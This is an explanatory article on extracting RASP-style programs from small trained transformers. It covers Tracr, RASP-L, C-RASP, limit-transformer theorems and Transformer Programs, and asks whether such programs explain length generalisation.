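# Extracting simple programs from trained transformers, and whether they explain length generalisation

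## What a transformer computes, and what it means to write it as a program

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and, at each position, predicts the next symbol. The large language models in everyday use are transformers. Researchers also train much smaller transformers from scratch on one exactly defined task, such as sorting a list of numbers or finding the most frequent letter in a string. When trained only on short inputs, some of these small transformers also solve inputs three times as long, while others solve every short input but get every long one wrong.

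One proposed explanation for the difference is that a successful network has learned a short program whose steps are the same whatever the length of the input. If that is right, a person should be able to recover the program from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), read it, and check that the network's success depends on it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such programs from small models built like GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They wrote the programs in their own language, which is based on a programming language called RASP.

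### The parts of a small transformer

The model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed alphabet. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the algorithmic tasks, it is a letter, a number or a bracket, and a few extra tokens mark the start of the input and the start and end of the answer. Each token in the alphabet has a vector called its token embedding, and each position has one called its position embedding. These vectors are lists of 16 to 256 numbers, depending on the model. The computation starts by adding the token embedding and the position embedding at each position. If the third token is "n", the vector at position three is the embedding of "n" plus the embedding of position three.

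From then on, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each later component computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so the final vector is the sum of the two embeddings and every component's output. This makes the computation easier to take apart, because each term in the sum has a known origin.

Two kinds of component alternate. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, and this gives the position a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the query at *i* and multiplies it, number by number, with the key at each position *j*, adding up the products. The total is a score for the pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by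 the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and adds the average to the residual stream at *i*. With *y* for the vector at a position and *Q*, *K* and *V* for the three matrices:

$$a_{ij} = (Q y_i)\cdot(K y_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{a_{ik}}}, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, V y_j$$

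Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a weight of about 0.79 to one position and 0.11 to each of the other two. Equal scores give a plain average over all positions. If one score is far above the rest, the result is close to a copy from that position alone. The condition *j* ≤ *i* is there because a position in GPT-2-style models can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A layer usually has several heads, and the model adds up their outputs.

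The other kind of component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It computes functions that a weighted average cannot, such as whether one quantity exceeds another. One attention block and one MLP make a layer, and the models of Huang and colleagues have one, two or four layers.

GPT-2 also applies layer normalisation to the vector before each attention block and each MLP, and once more before the output. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. The division makes it harder to extract a program because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. The effect of any one term in the sum therefore depends on all the others, so the terms can't be cleanly separated.

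A final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called an output logit, for every token in the alphabet. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction.

### Inputs longer than any in training

Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs longer than any the model saw in training. Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted an answer, which could run to dozens of tokens, as correct only if every token was right.

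In one of their tasks, counting, the model receives two numbers, say 14 and 19, and has to write out every number from the first to the second. Two models both got 100% of the short inputs right but differed on longer ones. The model with one layer of four heads got 24% of the inputs between 51 and 100 tokens right, and none of those between 101 and 150. The model with two layers of four heads got 100% and 99.3% on the same two ranges.

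A model that only sees positions 1 to 50 in training never trains its embedding for position 51, so it would fail there whatever it had learned about the task. The experiment has to exclude this kind of failure, so it shifts each training input by a random offset, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also does. A 50-token input might occupy positions 73 to 122. Every position embedding then gets some training, and the test inputs are new only in their length, which requires the model to average over more positions and relate tokens that are farther apart.

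### RASP, and a program run by hand

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) so that each of its operations corresponds to a part of a transformer. A RASP program manipulates sequences that all have the same length as the input. It starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. These stand for the token and position embeddings.

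Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to `indices` or checking whether each token is an "a", transform each position separately, as an MLP does. To combine positions, a program needs `select` and `aggregate`, which together play the role of an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and produces a square grid that records whether the condition holds for each pair of positions. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key less than query", the first row of the grid has one true entry, the second has two and the third has three. `aggregate` takes a grid and a sequence of values, and for each row averages the values at the true entries. Given the values 10, 20 and 30, the grid in this example yields 10, 15 and 20.

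RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program that needed more steps for longer inputs would not fit into a transformer.

A histogram program shows the operations at work. Its task is to write, under each letter of a string, how often that letter occurs. For "banana" the right answer is 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3. The obvious plan is for each position to select all positions with the same letter and count them, but `aggregate` only averages, and the average of any number of ones is one. Weiss and colleagues get round this with a marker placed in front of the string, at position 0:

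```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share = aggregate(same, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
count = 1/share - 1
```

Each position selects the marker and the occurrences of its own letter. The second line takes a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere and averages it over the selected positions, which gives one divided by the number of selected positions. The third line inverts this fraction and subtracts 1 for the marker.

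| Position | Letter | Positions selected | `share` | `count` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 3 | n | 0, 3, 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 4 | a | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 5 | n | 0, 3, 5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 6 | a | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1/4 | 3 |

In a transformer the first two lines need a single attention head, with high and equal scores for the selected positions and strongly negative scores for the rest. The third line needs an MLP. So the program fits into one layer with one head, and when Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer of that size on the task it reached 100% accuracy, with an attention pattern that looked like the program's. (Their transformers let every position see the whole string. In a GPT-2-style model, where a position sees only what precedes it, the same three lines produce running counts: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3.)

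No step in the program uses the length of the string, and the program is equally correct for six letters and for six hundred. This is why a short program looks like a good explanation of length generalisation. But the argument assumes that division is exact, as it is in the program, whereas an MLP only learns to approximate division on the fractions in its training data. Counts of 5 and 6 correspond to shares of about 0.167 and 0.143, which are much easier to tell apart than the shares for counts of 100 and 101, about 0.0099 and 0.0098. A network could therefore follow the right procedure and still fail on long strings because one of its steps is not precise enough.

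### Compiling a program and extracting one

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler first traces which operations depend on which and works out what values each variable can take. It then turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head, and assigns them to layers so that each comes after the operations it depends on. Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream. Finally, the compiler writes out the weight matrices. The resulting models have no layer normalisation.

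One Tracr example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are an "x". The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the answer. We know what every number in the model means because the compiler put it there for a purpose. Tracr models are therefore useful for testing interpretability tools, the methods that try to work out what a network computes, because we can compare a tool's output with the right answer.

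Extraction goes in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program that accounts for them. The weights come without labels, and nothing in training requires variables to be kept separate. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the compressed models dropped unneeded features and stored the less important of the remaining ones in overlapping directions. They describe their compiled models as "not necessarily realistic", only as configurations that training could in principle reach. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still relies on Tracr for its known answers, but adds a step that converts compiled models into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. Recovering programs from Tracr's output therefore does not show that a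 method can recover them from an ordinary model.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate ordinary models into D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. D-RASP keeps the softmax weights of real attention, which RASP replaces with true-or-false values.

### Three different claims

Discussions of programs and length generalisation tend to slide between three statements:

1. A short program for the task exists.
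2. The trained model runs that program.
3. The model succeeds on longer inputs because it runs that program.

The existence claim is about a task and a programming language, not about any trained model. It can be established by writing the program and verifying it, as Weiss and colleagues did for histograms, sorting and balanced brackets. Showing that no program exists requires a proof, and therefore a language with an exact definition. Researchers use the existence of a program in one of two restricted dialects, RASP-L and C-RASP, to predict whether transformers will generalise on a task. These predictions can be very good. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure that decides whether a regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognise) has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised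 on the languages that have such a program and failed on the others. Still, this is a correlation between a property of tasks and a test score, and it doesn't show what happens inside any of the models.

Evidence for the implementation claim has to come from inside the model, because a model can solve a task without running the program written for it. For example, Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program for sorting that needs two layers. Each token first counts the tokens smaller than itself, then moves to the position given by that count. Transformers with two layers averaged 99.8% on the task. But transformers with only one layer averaged 99.0%, and 99.9% with twice as many heads, so they cannot have been running the two-layer program. The one-layer models' attention was close to uniform, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that they had found a different method that exploits the limited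 alphabet. They count how often each possible token occurs and use the counts to produce the sorted list.

Similar attention patterns are only slightly better evidence than a high score that a model implements a program. They show which positions a head gathers information from, but not what it gathers or whether the output depends on it. In a model trained to reverse strings, the second layer's attention matched the program's exactly, but the first layer apparently worked out the string's length differently. Training a model to imitate a program doesn't settle the question either. Weiss and colleagues also did this, adding a penalty for attention that departed from the program's, and reached accuracies above 99%. This shows that a transformer can run the program, but not that it would learn it without that guidance. Testing whether a model implements the program requires replacing a signal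 inside the model and checking that the output changes where the program implies it should and nowhere else. The program should also reproduce the model's answers on new inputs, including the wrong ones.

The causal claim needs still more evidence. Even if every model that generalises ran a short program, and no other model did, both facts might have a common cause. A small network or a lucky starting point could lead to both a tidy internal structure and good results on long inputs, without one producing the other. The two also do not coincide perfectly. Huang and colleagues trained models on 17 formal languages. Models showed length generalisation on 14 of these, and the method extracted programs for nine of the 14. For the other five, the models may work in some other way, or the method may simply have failed to find the program. Models that generalise poorly can also yield short programs.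 On a task that interleaves three majority votes, ten models differing only in their random starting point all scored below 90% on the longest inputs, but two of them yielded short programs that matched their behaviour.

Better evidence for the causal claim would be an extracted program that correctly predicts which long inputs a model will fail on, or a change to one step of the mechanism that destroys performance on long inputs but not on short ones. The abstract of the 2026 paper claims "the most direct evidence so far that Transformers internally implement simple RASP programs", which is a claim about implementation. The causal claim appears in the introduction, where it follows an "if".

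## Predicting which tasks should have a short program

Under the existence claim, a transformer trained on short inputs will solve long ones if some program for the task works at every length, and will fail otherwise, so we can predict the outcome before training a model.

Full RASP is too permissive for predicting which tasks should have a short program. Its elementwise operations can be any function on numbers, and its programs can do arbitrary arithmetic on positions. A transformer may be able to run such a program if its weights are set by hand, but have no realistic chance of learning it in training, so a useful language has to exclude those programs.

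### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, built RASP-L by restricting RASP in two main ways. Every variable is a small integer, so no step can depend on unlimited numerical precision. And a program can do very little with positions: it can compare two of them, or move to the next or the previous one. Halving a position to find the middle of the input is forbidden. A transformer would need position embeddings that support the halving, and embeddings that training has shaped to do this over 20 positions have no reason to do it over 50. (RASP-L also gains something: `aggregate` can take a minimum or a maximum as well as an average.)

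The conjecture is that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution is likely to generalise to longer sequences if three conditions hold: a single transformer can compute the right next token at every length, a RASP-L program can express that computation, and the training data are diverse enough to rule out every shorter RASP-L program that fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture rests on a simple picture of training as a search for the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, which is why the data must be diverse. In the counting task, for example, if every training sequence had the same length, a program that always stops after the same number of steps would fit the data. Models trained on such data did not generalise at all.

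A simple program for counting finds the two endpoints in the prompt. If the answer is still empty, it writes the first endpoint; if the last number written equals the second endpoint, it stops; otherwise it writes the last number plus one. Zhou and colleagues found RASP-L programs for this task and three others, but could not find simple ones for three more. They then trained transformers on all seven.

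| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | found | trained to length 60, near-perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent token | found | trained to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string of distinct tokens | found | trained to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | found | trained to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
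| Copy a string of two repeating tokens | not found | failed |
| Add two numbers | not found | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens on |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | not found | no better than chance from 5 extra tokens on |

The two copying tasks show the effect of RASP-L's restriction on positions. If all tokens are distinct, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and output the token that followed it there. This is an induction head, and RASP-L can express it. If the string contains only two letters, each letter has many earlier occurrences, and the model has to use arithmetic on positions to find the right one.

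The table has two weaknesses as evidence for the conjecture. The failures on addition and parity were already well known in 2023, so accounting for them was not a new prediction. Also, "not found" only means that Zhou and colleagues could not write a program. RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task lies outside it.

### Changing the format of a task

The better test was to change a task so that a short program became possible and see whether the model's performance changed with it. For parity, the obvious method is to read the string from left to right and flip a running answer at every 1. With its fixed number of layers, a transformer can't do this in one pass. But it produces its answer one token at a time and can read what it has already written. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the model write out the running answer, and put a letter in front of each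 digit as a label. The input 00110 becomes

`a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0`

and the model has to write `+ c - d +`, where `+` means even so far and `-` means odd. Each new token now needs only one step: find the next label that stands before a 1, or flip the last sign. With this format, some models trained on lengths up to 30 were perfect at length 50, and all of those trained on lengths up to 40 were.

Addition needed the same labels, and the order of the answer's digits also mattered. When the answer is written from the last digit to the first, the model can work out the carry for each digit from what it has just written. In the usual order, the first digit may depend on a carry that runs through the whole number, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. A RASP-L program for the usual order exists, but it is much longer. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most models that wrote the answer in reverse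 got every sum right once training went beyond 40 digits, while models that used the usual order failed. When Zhou and colleagues made long carries common in the training data for the usual order, those models generalised too. This is what the diversity condition implies, since a program that ignores long carries no longer fits the data.

Extra written steps can hurt performance. For the most-frequent-token task, which already has a short program, Zhou and colleagues designed intermediate steps that look natural to a person but need a more complex RASP-L program. Models trained with these steps learned more slowly and did worse on long inputs, even when scored only on the final answer.

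These experiments support the conjecture better than the table does, although a format change rarely affects program length alone. Labels, for example, shorten the RASP-L program but also make the task easier by almost any other standard. Another experiment tests RASP-L program length against a rival measure of simplicity, the degree of the polynomial that expresses a function. The transformer had to say whether 20 bits were all 1, and in training the last five always were. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data ignores those five bits, while the shortest RASP-L program checks all 20 for a 0. When a 0 appeared among the last five bits at test time, the transformer got every case right, as the RASP-L program would.

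Zhou and colleagues call their claim "phenomenological", as opposed to mechanistic. They do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program.

### C-RASP, a language that counts

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024. Unlike RASP-L, it has an exact definition. A program is a fixed list of lines, each of which computes one value at every position of the input. Some lines produce true or false by checking whether the current token is a given letter, combining earlier true-or-false lines with "and" and "not", or checking whether one count is at most another. The other lines produce counts. The basic one counts the positions up to the current one at which an earlier line is true. Others supply the constant 1, add or subtract two counts, or choose between two counts depending on a truth value. The program accepts the string if the last line is true at the last position.

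Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, takes three lines (the last combines an addition with a comparison):

```
A(i) = number of positions j <= i that hold "a"
B(i) = number of positions j <= i that hold "b"
M(i) = B(i) + 1 <= A(i)
```

On the string "abbaa" the program computes:

| Position | Letter | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 | true |
| 2 | b | 1 | 1 | false |
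| 3 | b | 1 | 2 | false |
| 4 | a | 2 | 2 | false |
| 5 | a | 3 | 2 | true |

A transformer can compare the number of a's and b's in a string by spreading attention evenly over all positions, which gives it the share of each letter. Both shares have the same denominator, so the letter with the larger share also has the larger count, whatever the string's length.

Parity has no C-RASP program, which can be shown using only strings of a's. On such a string, "the current token is an a" is true everywhere, so the count of a's at position *i* is *i*, and sums and differences of counts are straight-line functions of *i*. When two straight lines are compared, either one eventually stays above the other or they coincide, so the result of the comparison stops changing at some position. A later line of the program can count the positions where the comparison is true, but this count is also a straight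 line from some point on. The same argument applies to every line of the program, so its output is the same for all strings of a's beyond some length, whereas the correct output for parity changes with every added a.

The 2024 *Formal Framework* paper by Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP with two kinds of positional information. Programs can then check the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, and can restrict a count to positions a fixed distance away, such as the previous position. The remainder check solves parity for strings made only of a's, because the last position equals the number of a's. When b's can occur anywhere, position no longer determines the count, and Huang and colleagues prove that parity still has no program in the extended language.

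C-RASP can express some tasks that are usually ranked as harder than ones it cannot express. It can recognise correctly nested brackets of any depth, and strings of *n* a's, *n* b's and *n* c's, which no machine with finite memory can do. The bounded Dyck language, where nesting never exceeds a fixed depth, is also easy, because the count of opening brackets minus the count of closing brackets must stay between zero and the limit at every position, and end at zero. But C-RASP cannot tell whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b, even with the extra information about position. A machine with two states can do this.

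### Limit transformers and the idealised learner

A program's existence does not explain why training would find it. Huang and colleagues proved a theorem that connects a program's existence to what is learned, but it assumes a learner very different from the training procedure people use.

The first difficulty is that "the transformer that solves the task at every length" may not exist as an ordinary network. A network of fixed width and fixed numerical precision can only tell a limited number of positions apart, so longer contexts may need wider networks. Huang and colleagues therefore considered a whole sequence of transformers, one for each context length, and defined a single mathematical object to stand for the algorithm they share. They call it a limit transformer. It has an unlimited context and parameters of fixed precision, and each attention head has an extra term in its score:

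$$a_{ij} = (Q y_i)\cdot(K y_j) + \phi(j,i)$$

The function φ can depend on the two positions in any way, so a head can distinguish infinitely many positions without the network becoming wider. Limit transformers are used only in the proof and are never built or trained. The theorem concerns limit transformers whose position embeddings repeat with a fixed period and whose φ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. Every program in the extended C-RASP translates into a limit transformer of this kind.

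The idealised learner works as follows. For each context length *n*, it receives the correct output on every possible input of length up to *n*/2. From all transformers with context *n* that reproduce these outputs exactly, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/*n* of the lowest possible. (It considers only transformers in which the effect of position embeddings stays the same when the whole input shifts.) Complexity here is a sum that includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and this term, where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the embedding of position *j* and the first sum runs over all heads:

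$$\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|(K p_1)\cdot(Q p_j)\right|^2$$

The term grows when an attention head's scores depend on position over many different distances. It penalises attention between far-apart positions that never occurred together in training, but it does not penalise width.

The theorem is that some limit transformer satisfying both conditions computes the task if and only if the complexity of the learner's choices stays bounded as *n* grows and, from some length *N*₀ onwards, every choice is correct on all inputs up to its full context *n*. The full context is twice the length of the longest training input. The core of the proof is that, if complexity stays bounded, the learner's infinitely many transformers implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, and the learner can no longer choose it once the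 training inputs reach that length. After finitely many eliminations, only correct algorithms remain.

The same framework shows that limit transformers that satisfy the conditions cannot do some tasks. If an input of length 2*N* is split in half, all the information such a transformer can use from the first half when processing the second fits into a message whose length grows only logarithmically with *N*. This is because its heads can only sort earlier positions into a fixed number of groups and use a summary of each group. Checking that the second half repeats the first requires the whole first half, so no such transformer can copy arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues prove the same for addition.

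The theorem describes an idealised learner rather than gradient descent. This learner has every short input, whereas real training uses a sample. It also finds a network of nearly minimal complexity, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. It minimises a penalty that nobody uses in practice, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialisation keeps the position term bounded in wide networks. Their transformers also differ from GPT-2 because they have no layer normalisation and multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. Finally, the theorem gives no value for *N*₀, so we cannot use it to determine whether training on inputs of up to 50 tokens is enough.

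The theorem supports predictions of failure less strongly than predictions of success. Transformers may still generalise from length *n*/2 to *n* on a task outside the class, because the proof only excludes success when test inputs become sufficiently longer than training inputs. It is also unknown whether some tasks without a C-RASP program have a suitable limit transformer. The claim that transformers will fail to generalise on tasks without a program is therefore mostly empirical.

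### Tests on trained models

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, with training inputs of up to 50 tokens. They found a program in the extended C-RASP for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. At lengths 101 to 150, models generalised on the languages with a program and failed on those without. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern, including the contrast between copying with and without repeated tokens. Older ways of ranking languages by complexity predicted the results much less well. The researchers chose each model's size and training settings partly by its performance at lengths up to 100, so only the results beyond length 100 are a clean test.

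Seventeen languages is a small sample, and the researchers had to settle each case by hand. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, published in August 2026, gives a decision procedure that lets a computer sort any number of regular languages into those with and without a C-RASP program. The main experiment covered 125 languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. A second experiment used 50 more deeply nested languages, 25 with a program and 25 without. Each model in that experiment trained on 10,000 strings of up to 200 symbols (a fifth of them held out) and was tested on 1,000 strings in each longer length range, up to 401–500 symbols.

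The models in both experiments had no position embeddings, so the relevant language was plain C-RASP. They had to give the current state of a finite-state machine as it read a string. The researchers put a separator after every symbol and asked for the state only at the separators, so that a model could not read the answer off the latest symbol. For each language, they selected the best network size and learning rate, then trained from new random starting points until five runs were perfect on short strings, with a limit of 1,000 attempts.

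In both experiments, the best run for each language with a program stayed close to 100% accuracy far beyond the training lengths, while accuracy on the other languages collapsed soon after those lengths. Averages over the five runs showed the same division, as did a repeat with ten times as much training data on 100 of the original 125 languages. Even some very similar tasks gave different results. For example, transformers generalise on strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", which have a program, but not on strings built from "ab" and "aabb", which have none.

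Of the settings that were perfect on short strings, the researchers kept the one that did best on the longest test strings. This favours success, which makes the failures very convincing, since even the most favourable setting did not produce length generalisation on a language outside C-RASP. The successes show that some network trained in the ordinary way generalises, but not that a typical one does.

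However, Li and Cotterell reported in 2025 that transformers consistently fail outside a class of languages smaller than C-RASP, which would mean that C-RASP predicts success on too many languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* suggests two reasons for the difference. Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but outside the smaller class, and they trained models to accept or reject whole strings, whereas the experiments that support C-RASP required an answer at every step. If the second reason is right, the prediction should also depend on the form of supervision, which C-RASP does not represent.

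### How long the training inputs have to be

A practical guarantee would need a value for *N*₀, or at least a method for computing an upper limit on it from the size of the program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no such method exists for C-RASP in general.

They assume a very capable learner. It is given a limit on the size of a C-RASP program that solves the task, along with the correct answer for every string up to length *N*, and it can check every program within that limit against those answers. It succeeds if *N* is large enough that any two of these programs that differ on some string also differ on a string of length *N* or less. But a program that rejects every string and one that accepts only some extremely long strings give the same answers until *N* reaches the length of the shortest accepted string. To determine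 whether *N* is large enough, the learner would have to determine whether the second program ever accepts anything.

Yang and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide this. They translate systems of equations in whole numbers, such as *x* · *y* = *z*, into C-RASP programs. Each string represents a possible solution, where the number of times each letter occurs gives the value of a variable, and the program accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions. The necessary training length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. This holds even for programs that nest counting only two deep, and for a class of idealised two-layer transformers.

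The result concerns the worst program of each size, so short training inputs may still be enough for majority or sorting. Chen, Ma and Li had already found a computable bound in 2025 for programs without nested counting, including the one for majority. Yang and colleagues add a bound for a fragment they call C-RASP₊, in which a program can add counts and compare the total with a constant but can't subtract one count from another. C-RASP₊ has the same expressive power as transformers in which every number has a fixed precision, as on real hardware. For programs in this fragment, training strings of length exponential in the program's size are always sufficient, and in the worst case some string of exponential length is necessary.

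Exponential bounds matter because they can turn a correct prediction into a useless one. In September 2026, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, examined a case where C-RASP appears to be wrong. Take parity again, but accept only strings with at most 2*k* a's. This bounded version does have a program, which simply lists the permitted counts:

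$$\#a = 0 \;\text{ or }\; \#a = 2 \;\text{ or }\; \dots \;\text{ or }\; \#a = 2k$$

C-RASP therefore predicts length generalisation, yet models fail at moderate values of *k*. This may be because the training strings are too short for the limit to matter. If the limit is 50 and no training string has more than 50 symbols, the training data are identical to those for ordinary parity.

Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to program length. The list has *k* + 1 entries, whereas the program for "more than *k* a's" is a single comparison whose length grows only with the number of digits in *k*. They prove that, for C-RASP₊ and for programs without nested counting, the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size, where earlier results gave a double exponential. The bound improves because any two programs that differ do so on some string that has a short description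 once repeated blocks are written as powers, and there are only exponentially many short descriptions. The new bound is polynomial in *k* for "more than *k* a's" and exponential in *k* for bounded parity. In their experiments, models generalised almost perfectly on the first task and failed on the second.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The bound gives a number of examples that is enough for an ideal learner, and Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge that it is only an upper bound, so it does not show that a transformer needs exponentially many examples for bounded parity. An experiment in which models fail also cannot show that they would succeed with more data. The analysis does not cover some tasks on which transformers do well, such as recognising repetitions of "ab", because the programs for those tasks lie outside both fragments.

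Even so, bounded parity shows that asking only whether a program exists is too coarse a test. Any task with a maximum input length is a finite list of cases, and a long enough program can contain the list. Majority differs from bounded parity because its program stays short. The original conjecture of Zhou and colleagues required the program to be short, but the exact version that uses C-RASP left this requirement out.

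## Choosing a way to obtain a program

C-RASP predicts which tasks transformers will generalise on. To find out whether a particular network runs a short program, we need that network's program. The available methods require different kinds of network, which matters because a program is direct evidence only about the kind of network it came from.

| Method | Network it needs | What it returns | Evidence about ordinary transformers |
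|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain a transformer during training | a special design, trained from scratch | complete code | none directly |
| Fit formulas to a network's internal numbers | a recurrent network, or a transformer of special design | short formulas | none directly |
| Train a second network to translate weights | so far, compiled weights only | RASP code, often with errors | none until it works on trained weights |
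| Rewrite a trained transformer and prune it | a small GPT-2-style transformer | a D-RASP program, if pruning succeeds | what standard training produced in that model |

### Transformers that convert directly into code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) changes the design of the transformer so that a fixed procedure can turn the trained model into Python. In an ordinary residual stream, the outputs of all components add up and overlap. The new design, called a Transformer Program, instead keeps a list of separate variables. Each variable takes one of *k* values and is stored as *k* numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Each component appends a new variable to the list and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

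Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Its matching rule is a table that assigns one key value to each possible query value. The head copies from the nearest position with the right key, or from the first token if there is no match. Because it copies from a single position instead of averaging, its output is again one of *k* values. For counting, Friedman and colleagues added a second type of head that sums over all matching positions. Each MLP reads two variables and is a lookup table, which the conversion procedure writes out by trying every pair of input values.

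Gradient descent changes parameters in small steps, so it can't switch a head from reading one variable to reading another. During training, each such choice is therefore a weighted mixture of all the options, with some random noise. A temperature controls how evenly the weight is spread, and lowering it gradually from 3 to 0.01 concentrates the weight on one option. After training, the researchers keep only the most probable option for each choice.

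In one task, letters and numbers alternate, and the model has to give the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the last letter. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. A two-layer model with one attention head per layer got every test sequence right, and its code contains an induction head. The first head copies each token to the next position, so the position of the "1" also holds an "a". From the final "a", the second head attends to the position with the copied "a" and returns the "1".

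The code for the first head also shows a limitation that matters for length generalisation. It lists where to look from each position (from position 2 look at position 1, from position 3 look at position 2, and so on) up to the longest input in training, rather than stating the general rule "look one position back". A person who reads the list will see the pattern and continue it, but the program has no entry for the next position, so a Transformer Program can be completely readable and still not cover longer inputs.

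### The cost in accuracy

Friedman and colleagues tested their design on seven tasks that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had used to illustrate RASP. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 in the two tasks with brackets. On five of the seven tasks, the best model got more than 99% of tokens right. On larger versions, with up to 16 tokens and an alphabet of 16, ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But the constraints don't always reduce accuracy. When tagging the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the Transformer Program scored 76.1 and a standard transformer 70.5 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms.

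Results on string reversal suggest that the difficulty lies mainly in training. A short program solves the task at every length. One head finds the position of the end marker, an MLP subtracts the current position from it, and a second head copies the token at the resulting position. A two-layer Transformer Program can represent these steps, but three models trained from random weights got only 23% to 24% of tokens right. The researchers then set by hand which variables each component reads and how both heads match, and left the rest to training. Two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%. When the second head's matching rule was also left to training, accuracy fell to between 18.5% and 40.3%. So even a network designed to represent a program may fail to learn it. We can't conclude that ordinary transformers would fail in the same way, since they don't have to make discrete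 choices.

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make the design easier to train and more flexible. Towards the end of training, they replaced softmax with a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never does. They made the attention heads blend the strict matching rule with graded scores, relying more on the scores when a measure of uncertainty is high. They also added position information to the numbers that the counting heads sum. They report shorter programs on every algorithmic task, although Friedman and colleagues had expected graded scores to make programs longer. The program for ordering tokens by frequency, for example, shrank from 1,334 lines to 894.

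Almost all these figures measure token accuracy, the share of individual tokens that are right. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) also reports task accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if every scored token is right. For each task, they trained 240 Transformer Programs of the original design and reported results for one selected program. All figures in the table are percentages.

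| Task | Friedman and colleagues, tokens | Lai-Dang and colleagues, original design, tokens | Lai-Dang and colleagues, adaptive design, tokens | Lee and colleagues, original design, tokens | Lee and colleagues, original design, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Double histogram (how many letters are as frequent as this one?) | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
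| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Order tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
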